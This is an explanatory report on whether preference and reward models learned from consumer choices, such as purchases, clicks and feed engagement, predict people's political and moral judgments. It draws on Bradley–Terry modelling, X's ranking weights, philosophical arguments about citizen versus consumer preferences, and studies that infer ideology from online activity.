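# Do preference models learned in low-stakes consumer domains transfer to political and moral choices?

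## What is a preference model, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options a person or group would choose or rate higher. Online shops use such models to order their product pages, streaming services to fill the home screen, and social networks to rank posts in a feed. Companies that build chatbots also use them in training. A model that has learned which of two answers people tend to prefer can score millions of answers that no person will read, and the companies use those scores to train the chatbot.

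Most of the choices that preference models learn from are small, such as buying a kettle, finishing an episode, liking a photograph or preferring one recipe to another. Models trained this way also rank news stories and score answers to political and moral questions. The kind of choice a model trained on is its source domain, and the kind people later use it for is its target domain. A model transfers if it predicts correctly in the target domain. This report is about transfer from consumer choices to civic ones, meaning choices about news, politics and moral questions.

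### From recorded choices to a score

A preference model learns from records of choices, each listing the options a person had and the one they took. The model represents each option as numbers called features, such as its price, length, topic, and how many friends liked it. In older systems, people picked the features by hand, while a neural network learns its own from the raw text or images. A scoring rule, usually written r, then turns an option's features into one number. The simplest scoring rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

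To get from scores to predictions, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises that to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The basic formula also ranks two terrible options just as it ranks two excellent ones, because it has no way to express "neither".

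Training means finding the scoring rule that makes the recorded choices least surprising. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sum runs over all N comparisons. Suppose the model scores A 0.4 points above B. The comparison adds 0.51 to the sum if the person chose A and 0.91 if they chose B. Training then changes the scoring rule slightly to lower the average. Each comparison's effect on that change is proportional to the probability the model gave to the option the person didn't choose, so confident mistakes have the largest effect. The formula does not include the person's reasons for choosing A.

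A reward model is a preference model that scores a language model's answers. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the formula above to their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### A feed ranks posts in much the same way

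Recommender systems, which pick products, films or posts for each user, use the same idea. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a system that learns a score s(u, i, c) for showing item i to user u in context c, such as the time of day or the type of device. The system learns these scores from logged interactions across many users, then shows the highest-scoring items first. The same method ranks items in online shops' product carousels and posts in social network timelines, so moving from selling shoes to ordering political news takes very little new engineering.

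Large platforms usually split the scoring into two steps. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a prediction module, which forecasts several reactions to an item (watch time, likes, shares), and a decision module, which uses those forecasts to settle the final order. Recorded reactions of this sort go by the name of engagement. On the social network X, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe it, a neural network estimates the probability p of each reaction to a post, and the platform multiplies each probability by a weight w and adds up the results:

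S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

After Twitter (now X) released its code in 2023, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained the same formula in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* He called it a standard engagement prediction algorithm, like those most major platforms use.

Li and Gao point out that estimating the probabilities is forecasting, which data can show to be wrong, whereas the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. In 2023 the weights were 13.5 for a predicted reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. By August 2026 the reply weight had dropped to 5. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays the other weights from that month: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow and 20 for copying the post's link.

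Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two posts even when the forecasts and users' preferences stay the same. Suppose the network gives post P a 4% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like, and gives post Q chances of 1%, 5% and 40%. On those three reactions alone, P scores higher under the 2023 weights, by 0.60 to 0.39, but Q scores higher under the August 2026 weights, by 0.30 to 0.26.

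Outsiders can often see the formula for such a score but not the numbers in it. The code Twitter released did not include its 2023 weights, which the company published separately. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. One factor reduces the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. Its default is 0.75, but X can override that in production, and outsiders cannot tell from the code alone whether it does.

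X's formula has the same algebraic form as the reward model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), which writes the reward that person h gets from an answer as a weighted sum of features, with weights w specific to that person. On X, the features are predicted reactions and the company sets the same weights for everyone, while in the paper's model, training fits both the features and the weights. The main difference is that a gap between two Bradley–Terry scores converts into a probability that someone prefers one option to the other, but a gap between two X scores doesn't, because X never fitted the sum to anyone's comparisons. Calling X's formula a preference model therefore means treating "more predicted engagement" as "more preferred".

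### New options, or new criteria

A domain shift is a difference between source and target domain, and it comes in two forms that need different remedies.

In a shift of options, people judge new things by the same criteria as before. When a streaming service that has only ever shown comedies adds documentaries, its viewers still want good pacing, a sensible length and a subject they care about. The model can still fail. Suppose viewers also care about accuracy, but every comedy in the records is about equally accurate. Accuracy then nearly cancels out of every gap r(A) − r(B), so the records contain almost no information about how much it should count, and the model may give it any weight. This does no harm until the service adds documentaries that vary in accuracy, when the badly estimated weight starts to affect the ranking.

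In a shift of criteria, the options can be familiar, but the person judges them by a different standard. For example, someone looking for a laugh judges a clip of a politician stumbling over a sentence differently than when deciding how to vote. In the notation of Barreto and colleagues, a shift of options changes the features but not the weights, while a shift of criteria changes the weights. They let weights differ between people, but the algebra also allows one person's weights to differ between occasions.

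Real cases usually mix changes in the options with changes in the criteria. When Le and colleagues tested reward models across datasets, they listed what might differ between them: the prompts, the style of the responses, the labelling instructions and methods, and the "preference policies", roughly the standards the labellers applied. Prompts and styles belong with the options, while labelling methods and standards belong mostly with the criteria. We cannot tell from a fall in accuracy between datasets which of these differences caused it, which makes it harder to fix.

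The test was zero-shot, meaning that the models got no training examples from the target domain. Developers normally test a model on source data set aside from training, which establishes whether the model learned the source preferences but not whether those preferences hold in other domains.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a preference model has two features, both on an arbitrary scale. One is how strong a reaction an item will provoke, and the other is how accurate it is. From a large body of entertainment choices, the model has learned a weight of 1.0 on reaction and 0.2 on accuracy, which seems a fair summary of how people pick something to watch in the evening. Someone now uses the model to rank two news items for a reader who, after thinking about what matters in news, would weight reaction at 0.3 and accuracy at 1.0.

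| | Reaction | Accuracy | Score with entertainment weights | Score with the reader's news weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Item B | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| A's lead | | | 0.4 | −2.7 |
| Chance that A is preferred | | | 60% | 6% |

The model ranks A first and gives it a 60% chance of being preferred, but the reader would pick A about 6% of the time.

If the reader judged many pairs like this one, the entertainment model's average loss would be 0.89. Predicting 50% every time, with no information about the reader, would do better, with a loss of 0.69, and a model with the reader's true weights would have a loss of 0.24. But when the more provocative item is also the more accurate one, both sets of weights put the pair in the same order, so an audit that happened to draw mostly such pairs would not reveal this failure.

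### Why more consumer data does not help

Collecting more data is the usual remedy for a weak model, and it works fairly well for a shift of options. More viewing records, especially those in which accuracy varies, would let the model estimate more precisely the weight on accuracy, which the comedy records left uncertain.

More entertainment choices cannot reveal a shift of criteria. Suppose the reader in the example either applies the entertainment weights everywhere or switches to 0.3 and 1.0 for news. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about entertainment choices, so a million more of those choices would only increase the model's confidence in the 1.0, the 0.2 and the 60%. But with these numbers, about seven news comparisons like the one between A and B would typically favour the reader's true weights by a hundred to one.

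Barreto and colleagues prove a similar result about new people rather than new subjects. They bound the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss across the whole population when m raters each judge n examples. The bound goes to zero only as m grows, and levels off above zero if only n grows. As an illustration, I assume 95% confidence, a loss scaled from 0 to 1, and a variance of 0.05 both within and between raters. With 100 raters who each judge one example, their formula gives a bound of about 0.10. Unlimited judgments from those 100 raters would lower it only to 0.07, whereas 1,000 raters with one judgment each would lower it to 0.03. By analogy, if the variation that matters lies between kinds of choice rather than between people, a developer has to sample more kinds of choice, and consumer data alone provides only one.

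One reasonable objection to the argument so far is that a large reward model is not a sum with two fixed weights. It can learn that accuracy matters more when a prompt concerns medicine than when it concerns a film, and it starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text about how people judge the news. Le and colleagues base their method on the hypothesis that the original language model already holds broadly useful knowledge for judging preferences, and that training on one narrow source can pull it towards the peculiarities of that source. If so, a model trained on shopping choices might do tolerably well on news because of what it learned before that training. The consumer choices would not explain this success, and a test would have to compare the model before and after training on them. Even so, the choices themselves contain no information about criteria that people did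 not use when they made them.

A small amount of target data can repair a good deal, but only if the model's features already capture what people disagree about. In a simulation, Barreto and colleagues invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They trained a model to find features that many raters shared, froze those features, and refitted only the personal weights for each of 500 new raters. Ten rankings from a new rater were enough to predict that rater's preferences about 70% of the time. But when they refitted the weights on features from an ordinary reward model, which had been trained without distinguishing between raters, the result was no better than without refitting. Similarly, if a consumer model has no feature for accuracy, refitting cannot give accuracy the reader's weight of 1.0. The simulated raters also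 had much simpler tastes than real people's views on immigration.

A preference model can have problems even before it is applied to a new domain, because its training records may measure the wrong thing. Clicks, purchases and viewing time show a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what someone does. A stated preference is what the person reports when asked. If the goal is to show people what they would want to see on reflection, but the records contain only clicks, more records will only make the model better at predicting clicks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm chose for them. Fixing this problem requires recording something else, as Meta does to a small extent on Facebook. It surveys people on whether a post was "worth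 your time", predicts the answers for other posts, and combines those predictions with others in a single relevance score, using weights that determine how much the survey affects the ranking.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether consumer preferences carry over to politics may mean any of three things, and evidence about one can look like evidence about another.

An analyst who has both the purchase histories and the party registrations of the same people can train a model to predict party from purchases. If owners of a certain kind of car in a certain region mostly vote for one party, the model will predict well. That accuracy is little evidence for or against transfer, because the analyst supplied political answers during training and the model used car ownership only as a correlate of party. The model didn't use any information about how the owners weighed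 price against comfort when they chose the car.

*Does a scoring rule learned from consumer choices rank civic options correctly?* This is transfer in the strict sense. A direct test would be to train a preference model only on consumer choices, such as purchases or viewing, then freeze it, have it rank policies, news stories or answers to moral questions, and compare its rankings with people's own. Ideally, the same people would provide both the consumer choices and the rankings, so that differences between people aren't mistaken for differences in the criteria they use in each domain. No published study appears to have done this. Le and colleagues come nearest in method, since they train on one dataset and test zero-shot on another, but their datasets all consist of chatbot answers, and each test stays within one broad category such as helpfulness. Barreto and colleagues test on different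 people but keep the same subject. Such a test also requires deciding what "correctly" means. In the worked example, the model failed when judged against the reader's considered weights, but it might have passed if judged by which headline the same reader would click on at midnight.

*Should a predicted preference decide a civic question at all?* Some philosophers would say no even if the model were flawless, because they think a citizen's judgment is a different kind of thing from a customer's taste. A more practical difficulty is that people disagree. Barreto and colleagues imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, and one that alternates in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They propose learning each person's weights and giving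 each person the answer they prefer, which works for chatbot replies and films. But a town deciding whether to close its main street to cars has to make one choice for everyone. Even perfect forecasts of what every resident wants would not settle how to weigh the 51% against the 49%, or whether the residents are owed a vote regardless.

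## Are political and moral choices different in kind from consumer choices?

The people who argued most influentially for a difference in kind were not thinking about preference models, but their arguments bear on three assumptions a developer makes when moving such a model from shopping to politics. The first is that each person has a single stable ranking of options for every occasion, which is implied by using one scoring rule in both domains. The second is that goods are exchangeable, so that enough of one makes up for losing some of another. A model that scores options by a weighted sum of features assumes this. The third is that a choice matters only through its effects on the chooser. This assumption comes from the consumer data, since buying a kettle rarely affects anyone else enough to show up in the records.

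### The shopper and the voter

The philosopher Mark Sagoff drew the best-known version of the distinction in 1981 in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, which attacked the use of cost-benefit analysis to set environmental and safety rules. He asked, "Would I vote for the sort of things I shop for?" and answered no, citing his own conduct. He had saved fifty dollars by fixing some traffic tickets, then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He loved his car and hated the bus, but voted for candidates who promised to tax gasoline to pay for public transport. He bought drinks in disposable bottles, but urged his state senator to ban the bottles.

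Sagoff argues that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to achieve what they think is right for the community. He quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who suggested in 1963 that a person's market and political "preference maps" (full rankings of the options) are inconsistent. If so, a model moved from one domain to the other has to predict choices made by different criteria. The distinction also casts doubt on the assumption about effects. Sagoff (1981), in *Economic Theory and Environmental Law*, gives the example of a US law protecting the air over national parks and wilderness. Its supporters may never visit those places, and are more likely to use the cheap energy whose production would pollute them.

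Sagoff also makes a stronger claim, that a citizen's view is a judgment rather than a preference. He accepts that markets can settle how many yo-yos to make or whether pens should have blue or black ink. But people's willingness to pay can't make three the square root of six, and he thinks questions about segregation or wilderness are more like arithmetic than like the choice of ink color. In his view, some answers to these questions are better than others, and people should decide among them by giving reasons.

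Someone could accept all of this and still think that a model can predict citizens' judgments, but the model needs features for the facts and arguments people have heard. For example, someone who opposes a dam because it will wipe out a fish species ought to change their mind on learning that the fish can live elsewhere. A model of pen purchases can mostly do without such features, because nobody has to defend a taste for black ink.

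### One person, several rankings

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) criticized economists for giving a person one preference ordering and expecting it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize what they think should be done, and describe what they actually choose. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

Sen's main counterexample is commitment, which means acting on a principle without expecting to be better off for it. He distinguishes this from sympathy, as when hearing about torture makes you ill and stopping it is partly a relief to you. You act from commitment if the torture doesn't affect your own welfare but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it. When people act from commitment, we can't infer what is good for them from what they choose.

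*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that Sen credited the economist John Harsanyi with separating a person's ethical preferences from their subjective ones, but objected that having two separate rankings gives no way to choose when they conflict. Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves.

Suppose a commuter ranks the car above the bus and the bus above the bicycle for comfort, but reverses the order when she considers what is good for the city. She thinks it would be better to act on the city ranking, though she drives most mornings. A model trained on her journeys will rank the car first. It will have no evidence of the city ranking or of her view that acting on it would be better. If the city then asks residents whether to close a road to cars, her answer may depend on this missing information.

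In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar structure in terms of desires. Sider's teaching notes, *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, define his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. A "wanton" has no second-order volitions and does not care which desire produces action.

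Frankfurt describes three drug addicts. One takes the drug but wishes he didn't act on the craving, another is content to be an addict, and the third, a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three could leave identical records of their choices. A preference model trained on such records learns which desires people act on, but not whether they endorse them. We therefore can't assume that the ranking behind someone's choices is also the one they would stand by.

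However, Sen's and Frankfurt's arguments apply to shopping as well as politics. People boycott companies out of commitment, and smokers who want to quit still buy cigarettes. Voters, too, can cast a ballot in anger and regret it. Both arguments are better evidence that values can't be inferred from choices alone in any domain than that civic choices are different in kind.

### Trades that people refuse to make

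A model that scores options with a weighted sum always implies an exchange rate between the things it weighs. If it gives a weight of 3 to each unit of workplace safety and 1 to each $1,000 saved, it scores any saving above $3,000 higher than a unit of safety. Raising the weight on safety raises that threshold, but a large enough saving will always outweigh the lost safety.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied people who refuse to put a price on certain values. He uses the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing a value that a community holds sacred, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money. He calls a trade-off between two sacred values "tragic." In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a million dollars on a transplant for one boy or keep the money for other hospital needs.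 Participants disapproved of an administrator who thought about it for a long time, even when he went on to save the boy. When the choice was between two boys, they viewed long deliberation more favorably. A record of the administrator's final decision would not show that he had weighed a boy's life against money, which is what participants objected to.

Sagoff reports the same attitude in law and in opinion polls. In June 1981 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that workplace safety rules did not have to pass a cost-benefit test, because Congress had already put workers' health ahead of everything except feasibility. In a survey he cites, 42% of respondents chose the statement that environmental standards "cannot be too high", the most popular of three options.

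People's refusal to trade moral values for money can be overstated. Feasibility limits how much they can give up to protect a value, and they give up nothing by agreeing with a statement in a survey. Tetlock wrote in 2003 that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. A model that allows trade-offs can also reproduce a refusal to trade over any finite set of options if it gives one value a large enough weight. For example, if no saving in the data exceeds $1 million, a model that gives each $1,000 saved a weight of 1 and each whole unit of safety a weight of 1,001 will always rank the safer option higher.

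A model trained on purchases will not learn that people refuse to trade some values for money. People buy cheaper cars with fewer safety features, so purchase records imply a modest exchange rate between safety and money. The model will apply that rate with high confidence even to questions on which the same people would refuse to bargain. Forced comparisons make this worse because people cannot reject the question.

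### The case for a single utility function

Many economists never accepted that people want different things as voters than as shoppers. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who helped found public choice, the economic study of politics, assumed in 1962 that a typical person applies the same overall scale of values to both shopping and voting. Economists call such a scale a utility function, and it plays the same role as the scoring rule r.

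Economists' best reply to Sagoff's list is that one utility function can produce opposite behaviour in the shop and at the ballot box. Suppose Sagoff would pay $20 a year to avoid the bother of returning bottles, and that clean roadsides would be worth $50 a year to him if all million people in his state returned theirs. If he returns only his own, he bears the full $20 burden and gets a millionth of the benefit, far less than a cent, so he buys disposables. A ban on disposables would impose the same $20 burden but give him the full $50 benefit, so he supports it. His choices differ because the purchase and the law have different consequences, which doesn't require him to have separate preferences as a consumer and a citizen. The same reasoning explains his support for a gasoline tax. The Colorado squawfish is harder to explain, since Sagoff said he had no earthly use for it, but an economist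 can include the fish's survival in his utility function as something he values.

Sagoff describes how economists assign citizens' convictions "shadow prices", which are estimated values for things that no market sells. He complains that an analyst who is free to choose these prices can justify any policy that has enough support. His complaint is fair when the prices are free to vary, but it has less force against a preference model fitted to one set of choices and tested on another, because badly chosen weights will produce wrong predictions.

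Even if the economists are right, transfer from consumer data still fails. The roadsides will be in much the same state whatever Sagoff buys, so a model trained on his shopping would learn little except that he dislikes returning bottles, and would probably predict that he opposes the ban. The error would come from a shift in options rather than criteria, but fixing it would still mean training mostly on civic choices.

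Researchers can in principle infer preferences from civic choices as well as consumer ones. In a draft essay, Edelman (2021) counts purchases, clicks, views and votes alike as revealed preferences. Edelman notes that these choices leave a record others can check, that they require people to set priorities, and that people often make them in private, where they are less tempted to signal loyalty to a group. But Edelman also notes that choices can misrepresent what people want. Someone who buys a car because there is no local transit counts as preferring cars, and someone who would move to another city if their friends came too counts as preferring to stay. A vote for a candidate also reveals little about the voter's view on any one issue, because it covers dozens at once.

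Moral choices in the laboratory can be quite regular. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people drove a virtual car towards unavoidable collisions. Participants mostly spared as many of the simulated people as they could, and other details of the scene had limited influence. A simple scoring rule would predict most of that behaviour. But the researchers inferred the rule from moral choices, so the result supports training on moral choices and doesn't show whether a model trained on shopping data would have predicted the same behaviour.

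### Self-driving cars: approving of one and buying another

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in June 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked the same people a moral question and a consumer question about self-driving cars. The surveys described a car that must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice its own passenger. The researchers ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015, with 182 to 451 participants in each.

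In the opening survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how the car should most morally be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the next survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

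The researchers then asked participants to imagine themselves in the car with a family member and rate how likely they were to buy each type, on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimizes casualties, although the average moral rating of the sacrifice stayed above the midpoint of its scale. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 when participants chose what they would buy.

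Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would like others to make the sacrifice. Despite the apparent similarity to the bottles, participants did not welcome a law that would bind everybody. Their average agreement with legally enforcing such sacrifices was below the midpoint in every scenario. Even for an algorithm that saved ten lives, the 95% confidence interval for average agreement was 33 to 46 out of 100. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

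These answers are a problem for both Sagoff and economists. On Sagoff's account, people answer questions about what the law should be as citizens, so their answers should follow their moral judgments. But their answers about the law were closer to their answers about purchases. An economist can explain the resistance to regulation by supposing that people put a very high value on their own family's lives, but that utility function does not produce the moral ratings. The surveys found at least two rankings, which did not divide neatly into one for the market and one for politics.

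A model trained only on the purchase answers would rank the protective car first, and would get the order wrong if used to predict moral approval. This is an inference from group medians, since Bonnefon and colleagues trained no model. Participants also didn't buy cars, so the "consumer" side consists of stated preferences about a product that hardly existed. The researchers warned that they had captured public opinion at the very start of a new issue.

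### Are moral preferences stable enough to learn?

All of this assumes that people have stable moral rankings for a model to learn. If their answers to moral questions change from one day to the next, a model could predict them poorly even without any shift between domains.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of those pairs were repeated in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled to make them harder to recognize. The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person made their more frequent choice for a repeated pair,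 so the lowest possible score is 50%. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, stability was 99% or higher. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, it was between 86% and 88%, and only 5 of the 52 participants were consistent on all six repeated pairs. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so rushing does not explain the inconsistency. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores under the weights the researchers had estimated for the participants.

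That sort of wavering isn't a problem for a preference model, because the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for it. If A has a fixed lead of 1.8 points for someone, the formula predicts that they will pick patient A 86% of the time. Changes in the weights themselves are a problem for the model.

To check whether people changed between sessions, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than the 74% for models of different people. But they also simulated participants who followed one fixed rule perfectly, and the session models for these agreed only 88% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule exactly. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's session models would have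 appeared even if that person had never changed.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues presented the larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It used eight patient features, and 404 participants completed three to five sessions each. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to sessions further apart agreed less with each other, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

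The researchers split participants at the median by how steady their answers were and by how steady their fitted models were. The 147 people above the median on both tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 below it on both kept using many features and kept changing how much each one counted. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this unsteady group than for the steady group. In three of four tests, its error rate for the unsteady group also rose with time since training.

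Some of that gap is unavoidable because inconsistent people are hard to predict. The rising error is better evidence that weights drift. Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether the weights drifted because people were tired or because they had thought harder and changed their minds, and they argue that records of choices alone cannot distinguish the two. A developer would want to ignore answers affected by fatigue and learn from reconsidered ones. Both kidney studies also lost many or most of their recruits, and the people who stayed may have been more conscientious than average. All the kidney allocations were hypothetical.

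Neither study repeated the same exercise with consumer goods, so an instability of 6–20% does not show that moral choices are unusually unstable. Shoppers may change their minds just as often between two similar kettles. Both studies found the most instability where options were close, which happens in every domain.

The two research teams instead point to a difference in the consequences of inconsistent choices. Boerstler and colleagues remark that it might not be so bad to choose a candy bar one day and a piece of fruit the next. If a model learns someone's snack preferences from a day when they were in an odd mood, they get the wrong snack. In kidney allocation, someone who is nearly indifferent between two patients may choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The choice still matters to the patients, and a model trained on Tuesday's answers could send the kidney to a different patient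 than one trained on Monday's.

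## How much do purchases, tastes and online habits reveal about a person's politics?

Few organisations have dozens of a person's answers to moral questions, as the kidney researchers did, but many have a record of what the person buys, watches or follows. Researchers have often tried to infer people's politics from such records. They trained their models on people whose politics they knew and tested them on other people, so even high accuracy is little evidence of transfer, as in the earlier example of car ownership and party.

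### Facebook Likes and Reddit forums

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. Half of them had liked 68 or more pages, for things such as bands, brands and films. The researchers compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀, and fitted a formula of this form:

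P(Democrat) = σ(α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀)

The function σ is the same as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but here it is applied to a person's score instead of an option's. The model can rank voters by how likely they are to be Democrats, but it doesn't score policies or news stories.

For party, the model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85, which means that if you pick one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model rates the Democrat as more likely to be a Democrat 85% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Labelling one person alone is harder than comparing two people from opposite parties. In an evenly split group, the model would label about 77% of people correctly if the scores in each party followed bell curves of equal width. Calling everyone a liberal would have been right for 65% of the 9,752 volunteers who had stated their politics.

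Some of the Likes were openly political, such as Barack Obama's page. Others were not, but they correlated with demographic traits. For example, people who liked Hello Kitty were more likely than average to be Democrats and to be African American, and they were slightly younger.

In *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022) tried to infer people's politics without using their openly political activity. They collected data on about 91,000 users of the discussion site Reddit who had commented in the same forum for political jokes. Users there display a label, usually based on an online test, that places them as left or right on economics and as libertarian or authoritarian on social questions. The researchers predicted each user's label from the other forums that person posted in, after dropping many of the most popular political ones.

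In the table, the baseline is the accuracy of giving everyone the most common label. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the baseline's mistakes that the model eliminates.

| What the model predicts from forum activity | Baseline | Accuracy | Mistakes eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic left or right | 56.1% | 82.4% | 60% |
| Libertarian or authoritarian | 79.0% | 82.0% | 14% |
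| Economic left, centre or right | 36.6% | 57.7% | 33% |
| Libertarian, centre or authoritarian | 52.8% | 55.9% | 7% |
| All nine combinations | 20.8% | 34.8% | 18% |

The accuracy of about 82% for social views is less impressive than the similar figure for economics, because most of the users were libertarians and always guessing "libertarian" would have been right about social views 79% of the time. The paper's abstract gives higher figures of 90.63% for economics, which is an AUC rather than an accuracy, and 83.09% for social views, which comes from a model that also used the text of people's comments and has a baseline of 79.42%.

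Where people posted was more informative than what they wrote, perhaps because everyone in the sample shared the slang of the same forum. The text of their comments predicted economic views with 73.2% accuracy, against a baseline of 54.1%. Researchers now also apply language models to such text, as in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026). Among heavy users, ten randomly chosen forums per person were too few to predict economic views, but 100 gave an accuracy of 81.5%.

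Some political forums stayed in the data, and people who display their ideology in a forum for political jokes probably care about politics more than most. Kitchener and colleagues warn that their model may do worse on people whose hobbies have less to do with their politics. Some evidence for this comes from Twitter, where one team found that published methods were up to 30% less accurate on ordinary users than on politically vocal ones. Stobaugh and Murthy (2023) cite that result in *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data*, where they predict party from the short notes people attach to payments on the app Venmo. Their sample was small, with 218 users from each party, and many of the notes were a single emoji. The model guessed party correctly 63% of the time, against a baseline of 50%.

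### Shopping, television and opinions

*Coming apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2020) compares several kinds of evidence about whether Americans call themselves liberal or conservative. It leaves out moderates and uses equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A large commercial survey asked people about more than 7,000 products and brands each year, from Dijon mustard to dry cleaning. Between 1994 and 2009, people's answers correctly predicted their ideology a little over 70% of the time. Liberals were more likely to drink alcohol and go to Starbucks, and conservatives were more likely to go fishing and eat Jell-O. Television viewing predicted ideology about as well, with 71% accuracy in 2009, although some of the programs were political. Whether someone watched *The O'Reilly Factor*, a conservative talk show, was by itself a correct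 predictor 57% of the time.

Bertrand and Kamenica tested how well opinions predict ideology using the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about subjects such as government spending, religion and abortion. After removing questions about party and presidential votes, they correctly identified ideology from the remaining answers 68.5% of the time in 1976, 74.2% in 1996 and 81.0% in 2016. So in the mid-1990s, people's purchases were nearly as informative about their ideology as their opinions on dozens of public questions. The consumer series stops in 2009, so it is unclear whether that was still true in 2016.

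The comparison is rough even for the 1990s. The opinion model used data from only 552 people, against 4,864 for the shopping model, which put opinions at a disadvantage. But the researchers filled in missing opinions with the typical answers of the respondent's own ideological group, which may have made that group easier to guess.

Some purchases reveal more about a person's politics than others. Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra (2022), in *Millions of Co-purchases and Reviews Reveal the Spread of Polarization*, studied which Amazon products people bought or reviewed together between 1996 and 2014. They found that cultural products were four times as polarised as any other segment.

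Their early attempts also show that a model can do well on its test and still fail on new material. They first trained a model on political books, using 1,116 that people had labelled liberal or conservative. It correctly classified 99% of the books set aside for testing. When the researchers ran it on the rest of the products, it classed 52% as conservative and 48% as liberal, because it had no third option. After they added thousands of hand-checked examples, including non-political ones, the final model classed 88.6% of the unlabelled products as non-political. The early model's failure was in transferring from politics to ordinary goods, the reverse of the direction this report examines.

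### What a campaign already knows

All these results compare a model with a guess that uses no information about the individual. A political campaign would want to know whether shopping data improves on the data it already has. In *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), submitted to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the political scientist reported that it had added very little. Hersh had studied the databases that campaigns, mostly Democratic ones, used between 2008 and 2014. The campaigns boasted of having hundreds or thousands of facts about each voter, but their predictions relied mainly on public records. Once a model included voters' age, gender, race and party registration, product preferences explained little more about how they voted.

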